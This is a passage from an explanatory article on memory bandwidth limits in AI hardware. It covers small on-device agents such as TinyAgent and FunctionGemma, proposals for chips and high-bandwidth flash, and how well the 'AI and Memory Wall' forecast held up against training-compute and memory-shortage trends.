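3. They reduced the weights to 4 bits, with some extra training to compensate for the rounding.

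| Model | Weights | Size (GB) | Time per plan (seconds) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | unknown | unknown | 3.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | unknown | unknown | 3.9 | 79.1 |
| TinyAgent-1.1B | 16-bit | 2.2 | 3.9 | 80.1 |
| TinyAgent-1.1B | 4-bit | 0.68 | 2.9 | 80.4 |
| TinyAgent-7B | 16-bit | 14.5 | 19.5 | 85.0 |
| TinyAgent-7B | 4-bit | 4.37 | 13.1 | 85.1 |

The 4-bit models are less than a third of the size but take only 26 to 33 percent less time. On a laptop with 100 GB/s of bandwidth, the savings of 1.0 and 6.4 seconds would both correspond to plans of about 65 tokens. The 4-bit 7B model would take about 3 seconds to write a plan of that length, and reading the prompt probably accounts for most of the other 10 seconds. Arithmetic speed limits prompt reading, so storing the weights in fewer bits hardly speeds it up. A laptop's limited arithmetic speed can therefore matter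 as much as its memory, even for one user.

### What TinyAgent does and doesn't support

TinyAgent shows that a model of less than 1 GB can do useful work on an ordinary laptop. On 1,000 test requests, the smaller model beat GPT-4-Turbo by 1.3 percentage points, which is within sampling error. The 7B model's lead of 6 points is too large to be explained by sampling error, but that model took more than three times as long as GPT-4-Turbo.

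The test also favoured TinyAgent, whose training examples came from the same process as the test examples, so it could learn the style of plan that scored well. GPT-4-Turbo had no such training and probably lost some points for reasonable plans that differed from the reference. As Erdogan and colleagues describe it, the score depends on choosing the right functions in the right order, so a plan with the wrong meeting time could presumably still pass.

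TinyAgent did very badly outside its 16 functions. *TinyLLM* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested it and other small models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test that covers many kinds of functions and includes multi-turn tasks, which require several exchanges with the user.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Overall (%) | Multi-turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-3b | 3 | 65.7 | 55.6 |
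| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 62.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 55.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 45.8 | 1.4 |
| TinyAgent-1.1B | 1.1 | 19.7 | 0.0 |

TinyAgent scored no better than the untrained TinyLlama it was built on. Haque and colleagues attribute this to its size, but Qwen3-0.6B did much better at only about half the size. The output format may have been part of the problem. TinyAgent succeeded only at recognizing when no function was suitable, as one would expect if the scoring software couldn't read its plans. The multi-turn scores are more informative about small models in general, because they fall steeply as models get smaller, even among the Qwen models.

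TinyAgent also depended on a large hosted model for its training data. Its users get privacy and can work offline, but small models of this kind spread abilities that larger models already have, so someone still has to build the larger models.

### On-device assistants in 2025 and 2026

Google has since turned a similar approach into developer tools. *On-device small language models with multimodality, RAG, and Function Calling* (Sherwood, Chan and colleagues, 2025) announced a function-calling library for phones and support for more than a dozen small models. Google's *FunctionGemma*, released in late 2025, has 270 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the smaller TinyAgent model. It turns requests such as "Turn on the flashlight" into commands for a phone's operating system.

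FunctionGemma also needs training for each application. On Google's test of phone commands, further training raised its accuracy from 58 to 85 percent. (Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma* page gives the relative gain, 47 percent.) Google suggests that the model handle common commands and pass harder ones to a larger model, such as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In February 2026, Zheng, Ferev and Law still called bringing this ability to phones "a formidable task" in *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery*.

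The models built into phones are somewhat larger, typically with 2 to 5 billion parameters, according to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a talk by Cormac Brick, technical lead of Google AI Edge. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, such models take up 1 to 2.5 GB and could produce at most 40 to 100 tokens per second with 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth. In *Why Large?*, Brick (2026) argues that cheap devices and robots need still smaller models, especially while DRAM is scarce and expensive. He also recommends training them on synthetic data, as TinyAgent's developers did.

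Local models are useful for short, well-defined commands, but they can't yet replace large hosted models on long tasks or questions that need broad knowledge. Even a DGX Spark, with 128 GB of memory, can hold at most about 227 billion parameters in 4 bits, and that leaves no room for the KV cache. Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, needs 562.5 GB for its weights alone.

### Chips with less arithmetic and more memory

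Gholami and colleagues also argue that chip designers should give up some peak arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) for a better balance with memory bandwidth, because it is very hard to increase both together. General-purpose processors (CPUs) have well-developed caches and do better than graphics processors (GPUs) on some memory-bound work, such as large recommendation systems, but their peak FLOP/s is about ten times lower. The proposed chip would fall between the two, with better caches and more DRAM, possibly in several tiers of different speeds. More DRAM per chip would let a model run on fewer chips, reducing the data exchanged between them.

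The larger DRAM would probably help language models more than the caches would. A cache saves time when a program uses the same data repeatedly, but a model serving one user reads each weight once per token. A 50 MB cache, like the H100's, could hold only about 1 percent of a 4 GB model. *AI and Memory Wall* outlines the design only briefly, with no simulation or estimate of how much arithmetic capacity to give up.

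*Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* describes a more detailed hardware experiment. The researchers started with an accelerator for image-recognition networks, generated with Gemmini, an open-source tool for designing such chips. When they ran BERT on it, it used less than 1 percent of its arithmetic capacity. Matrix multiplications accounted for over 99 percent of the FLOPs, but other operations took 96 percent of the time. The accelerator couldn't do steps such as normalization, so it had to send them to a CPU, which also meant converting numbers between integer and floating-point formats.

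The researchers made three changes:

- They shrank the memory for weights and inputs from 256 to 64 kB and enlarged the memory for partial results from 64 to 256 kB. This cut the time for matrix multiplications by 36 percent with no increase in total memory.
- They added circuits for the missing steps and switched to I-BERT, a version of BERT that uses only integers. With these changes, BERT ran 39.6 times as fast, while the new circuits increased the chip's area by 5 to 15 percent.
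- They used an automated search to find a model design that suited the chip. For a small language model, this cut energy multiplied by running time by a factor of 2.24 with almost no loss of quality.

The measured speedup was 39.6 times, which is very large but partly reflects how unsuitable the original accelerator was. The survey's abstract reports "up to 88.7× speedup", but that figure is the 39.6-fold speedup multiplied by a 2.24-fold improvement in energy use. The conclusion correctly describes it as an improvement in energy multiplied by time. The experiment shows that designing a model and a chip together can improve both speed and energy use. It doesn't test the proposal in *AI and Memory Wall*, because the researchers kept the same number of multipliers and ran an encoder, which is much less memory-bound than a chatbot producing an answer.

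### Ma and Patterson's proposals

Xiaoyu Ma and David Patterson, both at Google, reach a similar diagnosis. They call chips with very high FLOP/s a mismatch for decode, and they recommend four directions for research:

- **High-bandwidth flash:** stacks of flash memory that hold about ten times as much as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside today's AI chips, and can be read about as quickly.
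- **Processing near memory:** processors on separate chips placed close to the memory.
- **3D stacking:** memory and processors stacked vertically, with many short connections between them. One version would keep HBM's bandwidth but use a half to a third of the power.
- **Faster links between chips:** networks designed to deliver small messages with little delay, since decode sends many small messages.

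Stacked chips are hard to cool, so Ma and Patterson suggest running the processors at a lower speed, which slows decode only slightly. This is a concrete version of the trade-off that Gholami and colleagues propose. The two groups disagree somewhat about the links, since Gholami and colleagues emphasize bandwidth, while Ma and Patterson consider delay more important for inference.

Ma and Patterson think putting small processors directly on the memory chips might work for phones, where HBM is not feasible. They reject that approach for data centers because software would have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact. Phones run smaller models for one user, which makes the division easier and produces less heat.

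### Storing weights in flash

Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights, which don't change during inference. The KV cache changes with every token, so it has to stay in DRAM. Flash also takes microseconds to start a read, compared with tens of nanoseconds for DRAM, and reads data in blocks of about 4 kB. The table uses Ma and Patterson's approximate figures, and the last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

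| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Read bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash, one stack | 512 | 1,638 | under 80 | 0.31 s |
| HBM4, one stack | 48 | 1,638 | 40 | 0.03 s |
| LPDDR5, one module | 16 | 51 | 3 | 0.31 s |
| Ordinary flash card | 4,096 | 4 | 50 | 17 minutes |

A conventional model that filled a stack of high-bandwidth flash would produce only about 3 tokens per second, because the chip would have to read the whole model for each token. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this problem. Kimi K2.5 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, or about 18 GB at 4-bit precision.

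Ha and colleagues, who work at the memory manufacturer SK hynix, apply this idea to a personal computer. Their proposed machine, HyPAIC, adds two stacks of flash to a DGX Spark, with 1,152 GB of capacity and 2 TB/s of bandwidth in total. The weights go in flash and the KV cache in the existing DRAM, so the chip can read both at once. The machine hides the delay in starting a read by fetching weights in advance and predicting which experts it will need. The connections to the flash take up space on the chip, which reduces its peak arithmetic speed by 10 percent.

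In simulations, one HyPAIC ran Kimi K2.5 about as fast as eight linked DGX Sparks, which together would cost about $37,600. The table shows tokens per second for a single request, including the time to read the prompt.

| Prompt (tokens) | Answer (tokens) | Eight DGX Sparks | One HyPAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32,000 | 72 | 75 |
| 32,000 | 32,000 | 59 | 54 |
| 32,000 | 2,000 | 53 | 40 |

HyPAIC's rated power is 560 watts, compared with 1,920 for the eight computers. If machines like this become affordable, individuals could run very large open models at home, and access would depend less on making models small.

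However, nobody has built one, and the specifications of the flash are still changing. The simulations leave out error correction, wear management and other overheads of flash, and Ha and colleagues acknowledge that cooling 560 watts in a small case would be difficult. SK hynix is also helping to develop high-bandwidth flash, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Poor prediction of experts has little effect on the simulated speeds, though, which fell by at most 8 percent even when only 20 percent of the predictions were correct.

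### Why peak arithmetic speed still matters

HyPAIC does worst with long prompts and short answers, where eight computers have far more arithmetic speed than it does for reading the prompt. Training also needs arithmetic speed because, as Ma and Patterson point out, it processes many tokens in parallel, like reading a prompt.

The earlier H100 example with 240 users shows how much time a busy service could lose on a chip with slower arithmetic. Each decode step spent about seven times as long reading memory as on arithmetic, so a chip with a seventh of the arithmetic speed could decode just as fast. But that chip would take about 70 seconds to process 240 prompts of 2,000 tokens each, instead of about 10. At 40 milliseconds per step, decoding 500-token answers would take 20 seconds on either chip, so the whole job would take about 90 seconds instead of 30.

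Data centers can get around this by using different servers for prefill and decode, as many already do. They could then buy chips with high peak FLOP/s for prefill and chips with more bandwidth for decode. Ma and Patterson noted in January 2026 that no GPU or Google TPU had yet been designed solely for language model inference. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, which generates tokens alongside Rubin, is a step towards such specialization.

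A personal device usually has to read input and generate output on the same chip, and an assistant that reads emails, documents and function descriptions may process many more tokens than it writes. Cutting arithmetic speed would also leave less spare capacity for XQuant and diffusion models, which do extra arithmetic to move less data. Gholami's group has proposed both using idle arithmetic units and building chips with fewer of them, and a chip designer would have to balance the two.

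## Does the memory wall slow the growth of AI?

In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami and his five co-authors also warned that the growing gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth "will soon make it very challenging to train larger models". They wanted researchers to redesign both models and chips in response. Companies have trained much larger models since then, although parameter counts have grown far more slowly than before.

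### The forecast

The argument has four steps:

1. From 2018 to 2022, the parameter counts of large Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, grew 410 times every two years. The FLOPs needed to train them grew 750 times.
2. The memory on a single chip only doubled every two years, so the models outgrew single chips.
3. Splitting a model across many chips runs into the slow links between them.
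4. The cost of training larger models would therefore rise exponentially, and even the biggest cloud companies couldn't keep up the pace for long.

Training takes more memory than inference because the chip also stores information about how to adjust each weight. Gholami and colleagues estimate the largest model a chip can train by dividing its memory by six. By that rule, a 40 GB A100 could train a model with about 7 billion parameters, while GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion. The second step may even overstate how fast chip memory grows. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in *Trends in machine learning hardware* that memory capacity doubled only about every four years.

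The paper's conclusion also predicts that memory will soon be the main limit on serving large models. This prediction follows much more directly from the paper's measurements. In 2025, Tomar and colleagues restated the gap in the XQuant paper and likewise presented it as a problem for inference.

### Extending the trend from GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, after training it with about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOPs. The table extends both trends from there. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the last column uses that rate instead.

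| Date | Parameters, 410-fold trend | Training FLOPs, 750-fold trend | Training FLOPs, fivefold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Mid-2022 | 72 trillion | 2.3 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Mid-2024 | 29,000 trillion | 1.7 × 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Mid-2026 | 12 million trillion | 1.3 × 10^32 | 4.8 × 10^27 |

No model came near the parameter trend. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, had 540 billion parameters, less than 1 percent of the 72 trillion in the table. GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion in 2023, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). Elon Musk has said that Grok 4, which his company xAI released in July 2025, has 3 trillion.

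Grok 4 is also the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. The 750-fold trend would have reached about 5 × 10^30 by then, roughly 10,000 times as much. Companies now publish little about their models, so there may well have been larger runs since.

Gholami and colleagues were therefore right that the pace couldn't last, but the cost alone would have ended it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, 750 times as much computation costs about 340 times as much two years later. A company that began with a $5 million training run would have needed $1.7 billion after two years and $570 billion after four. The largest known AI data center has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the trend had continued to mid-2024, a training run at that point would take this data center about nine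 years at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed.

The warning that larger models would soon be very hard to train has proved less accurate. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 10,000 times since 2020, by Epoch AI's count. The largest data center of late 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, according to Lee (2025) in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

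### Why parameter counts grew more slowly

Training compute has grown much faster than model size because developers now train on far more text. A standard approximation is

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the largest model with downloadable weights when it came out in spring 2026, according to The Decoder. The table compares it with GPT-3, using the sizes and token count DeepSeek published. The formula gives GPT-3's token count and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's FLOPs.

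| | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 175 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Training FLOPs | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek's model took about 30 times as much computation to train, but it uses fewer than a third as many parameters for each token. The whole increase came from using about 100 times as many training tokens.

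One cause was a change in scientific opinion about how to use extra compute. In 2020, researchers thought it should go mostly toward enlarging the model. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study found that existing models were too large for the amount of text they had been trained on, and that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion. A hundredfold increase in compute then calls for about ten times the parameters. This finding concerns which model learns most from a given number of FLOPs, so it does not depend on memory.

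Memory probably mattered more through its effect on the cost of serving models. After ChatGPT's release, inference became a large part of companies' spending on a model. Erdil argues that companies responded by training smaller models for longer, and by training small models to imitate larger ones. Reasoning models strengthened the incentive to keep models small, because fast and cheap decoding is worth much more when a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees.

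Erdil's estimates of model size depend on the same connection between size and speed. In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens per second, for $30 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second, for $10. He concluded that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion parameters, though he thought this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Mixture-of-experts designs explain why the number of parameters used per token has hardly grown, but not why total parameters have grown slowly, since they let developers add parameters with fewer extra FLOPs. Developers who adopted them were evidently willing to use more memory to save computation.

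The memory wall probably slowed parameter growth, mostly by making big models expensive to run. Erdil expected models to start growing again, because the Chinchilla correction could happen only once and better hardware makes larger models affordable. He gave a 60 percent chance that, after the next generation, the largest models would grow less than tenfold in three years.

### Communication in large training runs

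*AI and Memory Wall* measures inference for one request at a time, while training processes many tokens in parallel, so its measurements provide little evidence about training. The better argument for the forecast concerns the links between chips.

In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. The groups then combine their results to update the weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that each group has to receive about two numbers per parameter for every batch. For a model that uses all N of its parameters on every token, this gives

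FLOPs per number received ≈ (6N × tokens) ÷ 2N = 3 × tokens

where "tokens" is the number that each group processes per batch. The model's size cancels out, so enlarging the model doesn't in itself make this exchange a bottleneck. Spreading the batch over more groups does.

Suppose each chip does 400 TFLOP/s and can receive 50 GB/s, or 25 billion 16-bit numbers per second. To stay busy, it needs to do 16,000 FLOPs for each number it receives, so each group must process at least 5,300 tokens per batch. A batch of 16 million tokens can keep about 3,000 groups busy. Developers can enlarge the batch, but past a certain size the extra tokens improve each update very little.

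Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a fuller model of these limits, assuming H100s and a three-month training run. They found that data movement would start to waste a lot of computing capacity above about 10^28 FLOPs. Faster links between servers could raise that to about 10^30. At about 10^31, a three-month run becomes impossible, because layers and batches have to be processed in sequence and each step takes a minimum time. They call these figures optimistic because their model leaves out some data movement, but larger batches or wider, shallower networks could raise the limits.

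The 750-fold trend would have passed 10^28 FLOPs in mid-2023 and 10^31 in the second half of 2025, so the warning was reasonable for the growth rate it assumed. At the actual rate of about fivefold a year, training reaches 10^28 between late 2026 and mid-2027, depending on whether the projection starts from GPT-3 or Grok 4. Newer chips with faster links should raise the threshold. Training time may reach a limit at about the same time. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach nine months by around 2027, the point past which longer runs stop making economic sense. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

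### The cost of mixture-of-experts training

Communication already slows mixture-of-experts models. Their experts are on different chips, so in every layer the chips send each token's vector to the right experts and then collect the results. Engineers call this exchange all-to-all communication. *Expert Coupling in MoE Pretraining* (2026) measured its share of training time in a 12-layer model with 128 experts per layer.

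| Experts used per token | Experts on 8 GPUs (one server) | Experts on 32 GPUs (four servers) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 44.8% |
| 6 | 24.0% | 60.4% |

These figures include time that chips spent waiting for one another, and the model was small. But NVIDIA gives a similar figure for full-sized models in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). In designs like DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, the exchange can take up to 60 percent of training time before engineers optimize it.

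Larger batches don't solve this problem, because sending twice as many tokens to an expert doubles both the data moved and the arithmetic. The ratio between the two depends on the size of each expert, and recent models use many small ones. *LatentMoE* (2026) similarly concludes that communication dominates the mixture-of-experts layers when a service aims for high throughput.

Engineers can hide much of the delay by having chips compute while they exchange data. With this and other improvements, NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,233 TFLOP/s per GPU on its GB300 system. That is about half of the chip's peak speed in 16 bits, or a quarter in 8 bits. Besides communication, NVIDIA blames the loss on small matrix multiplications, uneven loads on the experts and delays in starting each operation. Matrix multiplication took about 70 percent of the running time for the conventional Llama 3 405B, but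 less than half for DeepSeek-V3.

Training compute has been doubling every 5.2 months. At that pace, losing half of a chip's speed sets developers back by about five months but doesn't stop growth. The loss would matter much more if utilization kept falling as training runs grew, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph predict.

The forecast also assumed that methods wouldn't change, and many did. Gholami and colleagues recommended recomputation, training with fewer bits, and Microsoft's ZeRO. ZeRO divides the optimizer's data among chips instead of storing a copy on each, so it can fit models eight times as large. NVIDIA's training software now includes recomputation, 8-bit and 4-bit training, and a distributed optimizer. Gholami and colleagues also suggested second-order optimization, which uses the curvature of the error to choose better updates and needs less trial and error. Gholami helped develop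 one such method, AdaHessian. However, second-order methods needed three to four times as much memory.

Training has also become more like inference. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, so part of the training run is decoding. Developers also train models on text that other models have written. Large batches make such decoding more efficient than serving one user, but when answers are long, reading the KV cache becomes a problem again. Gholami and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their chart of training compute because simulated environments then used most of the compute. The paper's argument about inference is therefore more relevant to training now than when it was published.

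### Cheaper tokens and total demand

The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Epoch AI found that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely by task. Scientific American, citing the AI Index, reported that using a model that scores just over 60 percent on MMLU cost about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and later only 7 cents.

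Smaller models were probably a major reason. The smallest model to score above 60 percent had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, so a chip had about 140 times fewer weights to read. Quantization contributed much less. In SqueezeLLM's tests, 4-bit weights made decoding less than twice as fast.

If demand for AI output were fixed, these savings would reduce the number of chips companies needed. But they could also increase that number. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. After a tenfold price cut, total spending rises if use grows more than tenfold. Reasoning models alone can cancel out that saving, since generating ten hidden tokens for each visible one multiplies the number of tokens by eleven.

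So far, demand has grown faster than efficiency. Google was processing about 500 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 and about 1,000 trillion in July. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In spring 2026, The Decoder reported that heavy use of AI agents was pushing DeepSeek's rivals to raise prices and cap usage. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

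These figures fit the Jevons explanation, but they don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became much more capable, and investors might have paid for the same data centers even if prices had fallen more slowly. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami and his co-authors expect small models to spread the use of AI, but they don't discuss whether total demand for hardware would rise or fall.

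### The memory shortage

Companies have got around the limits of individual chips partly by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, far faster than the bandwidth of each chip. That strategy depends on the supply of HBM. The International Energy Agency found that a shortage emerged in 2025 and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

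The chief executive of SK hynix, one of the three main memory manufacturers, predicted that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and that demand would exceed supply beyond 2030, according to a Reuters story of 10 July 2026 cited in *What Comes After HBM* (Morehead, 2026). SK hynix benefits if customers believe this, because they are then more likely to sign long contracts at high prices. But Morehead reports that all three manufacturers had already sold their production for a year ahead.

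The shortage has different causes from the memory wall. Memory manufacturing goes through booms and slumps, and in 2023 demand was so weak that Samsung halved production. HBM is also hard to make, and Morehead reports that as few as 75 percent of some 12-layer stacks come out usable. More factories could relieve the shortage without changing how fast any chip can read its memory. But the two problems make each other worse, because a chip that needs more bandwidth needs more or better HBM.

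Saving memory is unlikely to reduce how much companies buy as long as manufacturers can sell all the memory they make. A provider that halves the size of its KV caches can serve more users, offer longer contexts or move some chips to training. For now, methods like Gholami's probably speed up the growth of AI. They could start to replace hardware purchases if supply catches up and demand levels off. Morehead reports that Wall Street analysts think memory prices may begin to ease in 2028.
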